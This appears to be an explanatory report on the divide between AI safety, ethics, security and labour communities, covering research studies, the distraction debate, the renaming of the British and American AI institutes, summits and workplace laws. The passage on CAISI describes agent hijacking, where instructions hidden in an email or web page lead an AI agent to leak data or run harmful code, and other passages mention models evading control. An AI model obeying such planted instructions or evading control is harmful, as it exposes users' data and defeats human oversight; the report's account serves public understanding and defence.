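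A newer version of the study also measures how much the fields discuss each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, a language model, to rate the full text of each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They sorted the papers into four ways of handling the divide, and 95.4 percent fell under "disengagement". Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never mentioned the other field. Someone who improves a fairness measure may have no reason to bring up runaway AI, though the term "disengagement" suggests a refusal to engage. Without a similar count for other neighbouring fields, it is hard to say whether 95.4 percent is unusual.

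### Similar subjects, separate authors

The two communities rarely discuss each other, but their papers have become more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the fields year by year, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity rose mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. The two researchers caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform.

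This is consistent with the finding about co-authors. People can take up a new subject by reading about it, but they usually find co-authors through their laboratory, supervisor or employer, which change more slowly. The spread of chatbots gave both communities the same systems to study. A safety team that tests whether users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions will write about prompts, refusals and harmful answers, and so will an ethics team that tests the same chatbot for racist replies. Their abstracts may look alike even if the teams have never met. Similarly, the climate and biodiversity treaties both deal with forests but have different experts.

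The two studies also measured different things. Roytburg and Miller averaged collaboration over six years, so their figures could miss an increase in collaboration between the camps within that period. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tracked changes in the texts but did not examine who wrote with whom. Yearly figures on both coauthorship and subject matter, from the same set of papers, would show whether writing about the same subjects eventually leads the camps to work together.

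### Security and labour

None of these studies treats security or labour as a separate community. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its rules), AI misuse and AI weapons, but they instructed their language model to reject papers on traditional cybersecurity. Silva and Oduro also count attacks on language models as safety research. These choices make security look like a branch of AI safety. Bristow and colleagues, by contrast, list AI security professionals as a separate group.

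All three studies classify labour as part of ethics. Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include job automation, economic displacement and the surveillance of workers. Silva and Oduro found that 58 of their 4,226 ethics papers, or 1.4 percent, were mainly about labour and data work. Labour economists and industrial relations specialists mostly publish in their own journals, which none of the studies covered, so the low share does not show that few people study AI and jobs. Their absence from AI conferences is consistent with a third separate community, but only a study that included those journals could show how often they work with safety or ethics researchers.

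## Whether AI concerns take attention and money from one another

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom write papers together, but they may still compete for attention from the same reporters and legislators and for money from the same donors. Since 2023, many ethics researchers have argued that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from people whom AI systems already harm. Others complain that critics of these warnings use present harms as a reason to dismiss catastrophic risk.

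### The distraction argument

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it, and many ethics researchers attacked it. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes several of the critics. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited, and thought that a focus on extinction implied that other harms "are not happening or are not of consequence". The law professor Ryan Calo wanted time and attention to go to privacy, bias and environmental damage, because these problems already exist. Later that year Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms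 above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention.

Put together, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public attention, legislators' time and research money are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses some of them up.
3. What it uses would otherwise have gone to harms from AI already in use.
4. Those harms therefore get less attention and money than they would have had.

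Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited or that talk of extinction takes some of it. Most of the disagreement is about whether that attention would otherwise have gone to present harms, a claim critics seldom defend. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about face recognition, or one unrelated to AI.

Critics also differ on which problems the fear of extinction from AI draws attention away from. Blake Richards and three co-authors, writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from the British House of Lords that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, including cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. On that view, the money and time would go largely to security.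 The same article also objects, on behalf of the global South, that wealthy countries' fear of extinction encourages investment in a digital economy whose burdens fall on poorer countries.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price objects to placing the subject in the distant future and asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The complaint that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms holds only if attention and money are scarce, and so does the reverse complaint. Scarcity alone does not show which concern should give way, because that depends on how likely and how large each harm is and on what money could do about it.

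### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them to fit the data. One group read five headlines and short summaries about AI and extinction, a second read about AI's immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

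Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
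|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February increase was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall in perceived impact in May narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. It is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the June experiment, which used a larger American sample. Participants in every group there considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

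*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concluded from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the finding as evidence about individuals, which does not settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

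There are good reasons for that caution. Participants could rate every risk highly, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose among them. Comparing readers with people who read nothing also doesn't test what critics have in mind, which is an editor running a story about extinction in place of one about discrimination. And the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, while critics worry about the effect of years of coverage on ministers and grant-makers.

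The public does not seem easy to distract in this way. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children mobilised them most and messages about existential risk least. Campaigners who want an audience therefore have a reason to talk about present harms, even if they mainly fear extinction.

### Attention and worry during the pandemic

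Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis that people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. Some earlier research found that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test of the hypothesis.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, how serious they considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to their own families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 percent thought COVID-19 was. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" had more than halved,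 from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same combination in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. One of the researchers, Elke Weber, had earlier applied the idea of a finite pool to environmental concern. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States dropped by 80 percent in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

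So attention is much easier to displace than worry, at least over a year or so. Over longer periods, though, the two may be linked. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which merely directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. If that works in reverse, people could eventually become less concerned about a subject that stays out of the news for years.

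The comparison with AI is loose because a pandemic and climate change are separate subjects, while extinction and discrimination are both concerns about AI. A reader drawn in by a story about extinction might go on to read about discrimination, and people who become anxious about one danger sometimes become more anxious about others. But the same reporters cover both AI concerns, so the two could compete more directly for news space.

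### What reporters and legislators discuss

Talk of extinction does not seem to have dominated news about AI, which is one measure of whether it has taken over public debate. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 1,647 of them, or 3.45 percent, were existential risks. The method gave a front-page warning the same weight as a passing mention. The study also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles it sought, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented. But the share is small enough that even a generous allowance for both problems is unlikely to change the conclusion.

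Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 reports that US state AI committees had published. Misinformation appeared in 44 percent of the reports, and none discussed AI systems that pursue their own goals. This fits the complaint that catastrophic risk is neglected better than the argument that it distracts from present harms. It does not show that attention to present harms caused the neglect, since the committees may have thought loss of control unlikely or a matter for the federal government. The reports also emphasised AI's benefits more than risks of any kind.

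The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how fully about 1,000 governance documents, most of them from the US federal government, covered each type of risk. In data from March 2026, the best-covered risks included attacks on AI systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Among the least covered were environmental harm, the concentration of power, and dangers from many AI systems interacting. Subjects that matter to ethics researchers therefore appear at both ends, and a typical safety subject is near the bottom. The model tended to overstate coverage, so the order is only approximate, but neither community appears to have gained at the other's expense.

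*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that job loss and insecure incomes made up 53.1 percent of what members said about threats. Labour concerns would be expected to feature heavily in such debates. Because the study leaves out debates on other AI subjects, its figures cannot show whether these concerns take time from safety or lose time to it.

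Documents and speeches also measure legislators' time only indirectly. That time is scarcest in full sessions, since specialists handle most issues. The R Street Institute describes three hearings in the US House of Representatives in April 2025, on competition with China, federal versus state regulation, and the government's own use of AI. None was about extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) reports that a year later, members of one House subcommittee raised leaks of government data, pornographic deepfakes, military AI and fears of destruction at a single roundtable. These are only a handful of sessions, and a count of hearings by type of AI risk over several years would be a much better test.

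The clearest example of concern about extinction taking up an agenda is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses. This division of labour was reasonable if those bodies did the work, but the summit could not make them do it.

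### Research money

The few available grant figures show no sudden loss of funding for AI ethics organisations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but did not say over what period.

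These organisations are prominent and would be among the last to lose support. Foundations can also take a year or more to change their priorities, so a slower shift in funding could have followed. Ethics kept its share of conference papers while safety grew, but the number of papers is a poor guide to funding.

No comparable figures are known for how much funding each of the four fields received in 2025 and 2026. Any total would depend on disputed definitions. An AI company that trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could record the cost as safety research or as product development, and labour economists often study AI under grants for research on employment in general. Much spending on security is also secret.

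Without totals, we can still look at who provides the money. A donor who gives because of extinction risk would probably not have funded audits of lending software, so that money is mostly additional. But when a company has one budget for responsible AI, or a public agency has one research programme, each post it creates for one subject leaves less money for the others.

### Can argument settle it?

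Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument around four supposed effects of talk about extinction. The argument holds that such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not yet exist. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

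Swoboda and colleagues find most of these claims unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise, for example, reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, over a hundred times the ten foundations' pledge. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. On politicians' attention, they cite President Biden's executive order, which addressed bias, fraud and job displacement, and California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

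Asking the three questions separately is useful because critics often see an effect they dislike and assume its cause. But the explanation about ChatGPT also weakens the philosophers' case. They point out that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while fear of extinction spread. ChatGPT could have caused that growth too, and the growth might have been larger without the talk of extinction. Their political examples are few and end in 2024. Migineishvili and colleagues note that the Trump administration then began to dismantle Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation. In that case, enthusiasm for AI did more than fear of extinction to weaken protection against present harms. *Nature*'s editors would reply that doomsday talk intensifies the race between nations, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

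Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, accept that AI concerns may distract from one another to some extent. A developer worried about bias might work on cleaning up training data, which a developer worried about loss of control could consider useless for preventing it.

Sætra and Danaher propose to calm the dispute by separating two debates. In one, people assess each risk by its likelihood and impact, as large companies do. In the other, they argue about the politics of risk, including who gains when a particular danger gets attention. Sætra and Danaher compare the risks of AI to those facing a chemical company, which needs one plan to prevent spills now and another to prepare for the end of its carbon-intensive business.

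This separation clears up a confusion. A company may exploit a warning that is true, so its motives are weak evidence of how large the danger is. But the assessment is harder than the proposal suggests. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people is one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, and if the chance is one in a million, the number is 8,000. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these figures, so the two sides would fill in the same chart differently and continue to disagree. Sætra and Danaher also concede that critics who regard talk of existential risk as part of a harmful ideology are unlikely to fill in a chart at all.

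### Where the argument holds

The distraction argument is weakest as a claim about public worry, where the experiments mostly contradict it. There are no figures to confirm or refute it for legislatures or research funding in general. It is sound where one person or committee divides a fixed amount of time or money between the two concerns. When the organisers of a summit plan its sessions, for example, an hour given to extinction is unavailable for discrimination. This narrower claim is also easy to check, because a company that has expanded its work on catastrophic risk can say whether it hired new people or moved them from its work on fairness.

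## How governments sort AI into safety, security, rights and labour

The organisers of the 2023 British summit left bias and job losses to other bodies, a choice that applied to a two-day meeting. Governments make the same choice for much longer when they set up an office, name it and decide which harms its staff will study. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from the name.

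### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better described what the staff had always done. The institute would study how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Bias and discrimination stayed with other parts of Kyle's department, which ran a competition for fairness projects and a programme on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that a system is fit for use. Kyle also warned that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control remained part of the institute's work after the change of name.

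According to Fortune (2025), the government stressed in its announcement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", while the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports the reaction of specialists who saw a turn from safety to national security, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

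Hogarth was mostly right about the past. A critic, Alondra Nelson, who had led work on an AI Bill of Rights in the Biden White House, had made the same point a year earlier when she complained that the British institute was narrowing safety to technical questions about future advanced systems (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). The institute's output since the renaming also looks much like its earlier output. In July 2025 it started a fund for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers hacking, biology and chemistry, and the ability of models to evade control. The report also covers people's emotional reliance on chatbots, which is a social harm, so the staff did not drop everything outside national security.

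The renaming did affect what the institute might have become. Its staff test models from the leading companies, sometimes before release, which few other public bodies can do. Kyle's statement did not give the officials responsible for bias similar access.

### The American centre

The American institute's mandate could be narrowed more, because it ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new tasks were to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, compare American and foreign systems, look for hidden functions in rival states' products, and guard American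 companies against burdensome foreign rules. Its tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The list omits privacy, bias, jobs and loss of control. The "demonstrable" standard is hard to apply to loss of control, because its worst form has never happened. Some of the centre's safety expertise stayed, however. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in mid-2026. Transformer's main funder also supports AI safety research.

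CAISI's publications have followed the task list closely. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, describes the centre's work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it leaks data or runs harmful code. The centre found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable to this than leading American ones. In January 2026 it asked the public for advice on securing AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft guidance on testing language models. A national security taskforce that includes the defence, energy and intelligence agencies kept growing after the centre was renamed, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

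In June 2026 even part of the security work moved to other agencies. President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of how well advanced models can hack. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He accepted that the NSA should handle serious threats but argued that open findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

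The centre changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the office had no permanent leader and that its staff had recently begun to report informally to the White House. The centre still publishes on evaluation methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale released a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with the centre.

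The two governments now divide the four concerns roughly as follows.

| Concern | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI Security Institute | No separate task in CAISI's 2025 list, though its staff include AI safety researchers |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | AI Security Institute, with defence and cybersecurity agencies | CAISSI for unclassified tests; Treasury, NSA and CISA for classified tests of hacking |
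| Bias and discrimination | Other parts of the technology department | Outside CAISSI; mostly civil rights law and the states |
| Jobs | AI and the Future of Work Unit, set up in January 2026 | Labor Department |

### What a broad "safety" costs

The American institute's troubles fit a warning from early 2024, when advisers to the White House were debating what "AI safety" should include. One person at their meeting told Albergotti that a broad definition mixed political subjects, such as content moderation, with less political ones, such as bioweapons. The danger was that conservatives would come to take "safety" to mean "woke AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair, and he suspected that some bias researchers were broadening the word to weaken work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute advised people to name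 the harm they meant. Albergotti compared the problem to workplace inspectors doing their job worse because they also had to retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

Nelson argued for a broad view of safety. She said that safety teams at technology companies had always handled a mixture of problems, and that action on fraud against the elderly, teenagers' mental health and the surveillance of workers all had some support in both parties. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a "boundary object", a term that communities can use to work together although each means something different by it. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the word for everything from civil rights to biological weapons, so each community could find its own concern there. Wang also sees value in the argument over the word. When Vice President Harris asked whether a deepfake made by an abusive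 partner was not "existential" for the woman in it, she was asking whose safety the Bletchley summit was about.

Later events only partly support the warning. Lutnick's complaint about censorship was the hostility the adviser had predicted, and the government dropped the subjects that had attracted it. But the narrower mandate did not protect the centre from other disputes. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration disliked Burns's former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer.

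### What "security" buys

A security label has two supposed advantages, money and access to secrets. There is little evidence that it brings money. The British government committed £100 million to its institute's predecessor in 2023, before "security" was in the name, and the American centre has remained poorly funded despite its security remit. Associated Press puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and gives the British institute almost six times as much. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Congress has considered raising the American centre's budget to $20 million in one bill and $100 million in another. Some members have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, because promoting commerce can conflict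 with finding fault in commercial products.

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later withheld key documents about the framework from a non-profit, despite an agreement that settled a lawsuit. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. Secrecy is harder to justify for a framework for deciding which models to test, because developers and the public need to know what it requires.

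The label also brings its own policy tools. In June 2026 the government briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites the restriction as a sign of disorder. It was an export control, which is meant to keep technology from rivals and does little about a model that might misbehave at home. Two years earlier, Wang raised the related objection that a race with China may increase the risk of catastrophe as much as reduce it, and that people stop discussing this trade-off once both sides of it count as safety.

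There is still a good argument for the British choice. Security agencies know how attackers work, ministers listen to them, and companies are used to sharing sensitive information with them. Transformer found that reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on their 2026 models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none, though the institute's larger staff may explain this better than its name does. Neither office offers anything to someone whom software has wrongly refused a job, but an office with a broader mandate might have.

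On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis objects that the word already meant machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field. Campaigners who want to prohibit such machines now use the same term that the government applies to all AI, including chatbots, so any bill against superintelligence will need its own careful definition.

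### From Bletchley to Geneva

The international summits changed their labels too. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Seoul summit of May 2024 gave innovation and inclusion the same prominence as safety. But 16 companies also used that summit to promise to publish plans for handling severe risks.

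France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Labour had its own theme, while safety came under trust. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. About 60 countries supported the final statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The British government said the text did too little on national security, and in the same week it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

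India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI and another with human capital, meaning skills and jobs. The other five covered inclusion, science, resilience and efficiency, access to computing, and economic development. More than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's declaration. Switzerland is to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency that year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

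The wider agenda brought in countries that had little reason to attend a meeting about hypothetical disasters. India, for example, has hundreds of millions of people who could gain from cheap medical or farming advice. But adding themes to the agenda did not connect them. The Delhi working group on jobs did not have to consider what the group on safety was doing. Agenda 21 similarly listed poverty and climate together, while separate treaties set the obligations. Technical work on catastrophic risk meanwhile moved from the summits to an international scientific report and a network of government institutes. In December 2025 that network also dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for measurement, evaluation and science.

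### Labour's separate channel

Institutions that deal with concerns about jobs existed long before those concerns involved AI. The International Labour Organization dates from 1919. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference, so every proposal has to be acceptable to people whose job is to negotiate wages. No delegate represents AI researchers. In June 2025 the conference decided that new standards for work through apps, such as delivery and ride-hailing, should include a binding convention. The draft covered the automated systems that assign jobs and suspend accounts.

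Most of the laws on workplace algorithms concern how employers treat individuals:

- **European Union.** Since February 2025 employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A separate directive on platform work forbids companies to dismiss people by automated decision alone, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for similar rules in all workplaces.
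- **Illinois.** A law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, and obliges them to tell workers when they use it in hiring, promotion or dismissal.
- **California.** Civil rights regulators applied discrimination law to automated hiring tools in October 2025. The same month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which the state's unions had sponsored and which required human involvement in decisions to discipline or dismiss.

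Newsom had signed a law on catastrophic risk two weeks before that veto. He thought the union bill was too broad, which may have been fair, but a governor can evidently separate the two concerns even when a legislature passes bills on both in the same session. Illinois and the California regulators treated work as a matter of civil rights, so in the United States the labour and ethics concerns overlap most in employers' decisions about individuals.

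Rules on job losses are weaker. In March 2025 New York added a box to the form that employers file before mass layoffs, asking whether automation was a cause. Hardly any employers ticked it in the first year. AI may have eliminated few jobs, but companies also have little to gain from admitting that it did, and a manager who cuts staff after buying software can truthfully give several reasons. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Unions have won firmer commitments by bargaining. American video game performers ended a strike of almost a year in 2025 with a contract that requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital copy of them.

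Labour ministries and unions know workplaces and can enforce agreements, but their procedures are designed for disputes between employers and workers. If AI made whole occupations unnecessary within a few years, there might be no employer left to bargain with, and the question would pass to finance ministries and central banks.

### Are the concerns merging in politics?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, is the best evidence that politicians are treating these concerns together again. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, which opposes the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

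Both sponsors came to the subject from labour politics. Sanders had published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Casar organised construction workers in Texas before running for office. In August 2026 he led dozens of members of Congress in demanding information about security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September he complained that neither company had been open enough (Representative Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Casar had therefore taken up jobs, security and loss of control within a few months.

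A ban can address several concerns at once, including loss of control and job losses, because it stops the systems that could cause them from being built. It does much less about discrimination, most of which comes from ordinary software already in use. The joint approach may also fail in negotiation. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address loss of control fairly directly but help workers only indirectly.

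Wider coalitions have formed mainly against a common opponent. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Unions wanted to keep rules on workplace algorithms, child-safety groups wanted rules on chatbots, and AI-risk campaigners wanted rules on advanced models. All of them opposed the measure, as did many state governments, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. These groups did not need to agree on which state laws were good. The strategists behind nuclear arms control were also an alliance of factions with shared rivals.

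In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Democratic presidents. In March 2026 the institute helped bring unions and religious groups into a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which combined human control over AI with protection for children and limits on corporate power. Signing either statement required little. Much stronger evidence that the fields are merging would be a union spending its own money to lobby for tests of dangerous models, or an AI-risk group doing so for a bill on worker dismissals.

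Polls show that many people hold several of these concerns at once, but they measure the overlap less precisely than campaigners suggest. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 77 percent of Americans worried that AI would cause political chaos and 71 percent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. Since these add up to 148 percent, at least 48 percent of respondents had both worries. This method is less useful for less common fears. A YouGov survey that year found 43 percent concerned that AI could end the human race. If the two samples were alike, the share worried about both extinction and jobs could be anything from 14 to 43 percent. Pollsters could settle this by publishing how the same respondents answered each question.

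Even if the same people held every concern about AI, the institutions that handle those concerns would stay separate. A voter worried about both hiring software and cyberattacks would still have to write to a different committee about each.

### Which conditions for division are met

The history of the UN and the US government suggested six conditions under which a broad concern divides into separate policy fields. The table applies them to AI, using evidence mostly from the United States, Britain and the AI summits.

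| Condition | Safety | Ethics | Security | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders delegate it to a separate body | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its experts differ from others in values and evidence | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unmeasured |
| Funders with their own purposes define the research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Jobs and budgets depend on it alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Negotiators can settle it without the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
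| Nobody with power over the specialists wants it joined | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Ethics meets every condition. The British government moved work on bias out of its best-equipped AI office, and the American government removed it from the list of tasks. The new alliances between labour and AI-risk campaigners offer ethics the least.

Safety and security partly overlap. The same British staff study hacking and loss of control, often by testing the same model, and the American centre employs specialists in both. This combination may last, or security may be absorbing the part of safety that is useful to it. The American orders of 2026 suggest the latter, because they assigned hacking tests to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies but gave no one a matching duty to test for loss of control.

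Labour has the most separate institutions of the four fields, but its specialists depend least on AI for their living. A union official or labour economist can work on AI this year and pensions the next, so they have less to lose from working with the other fields than someone whose whole career is in AI safety or ethics. That may be why politicians from the labour movement have been able to move into other areas of AI policy so quickly.

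The last condition is changing fastest. In September 2026, some House Democrats wanted to delay the congressional recess until AI safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. They were in the minority and could not force a vote. The World Bank changed its practices when its largest shareholder pressed it to, but so far no one with comparable power over the AI agencies has asked them to work together on all four concerns.

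## Which catastrophic AI risks the rules cover and which they leave out

An office such as Britain's AI Security Institute can study a danger that no law obliges anyone to reduce. Which catastrophic risks carry legal duties depends on the wording of the rules, and five texts written since 2024 are specific enough to compare:

- **The EU code.** The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for companies that make the most capable models. Signing is voluntary. Its drafting chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describe the code as one way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act makes compulsory.
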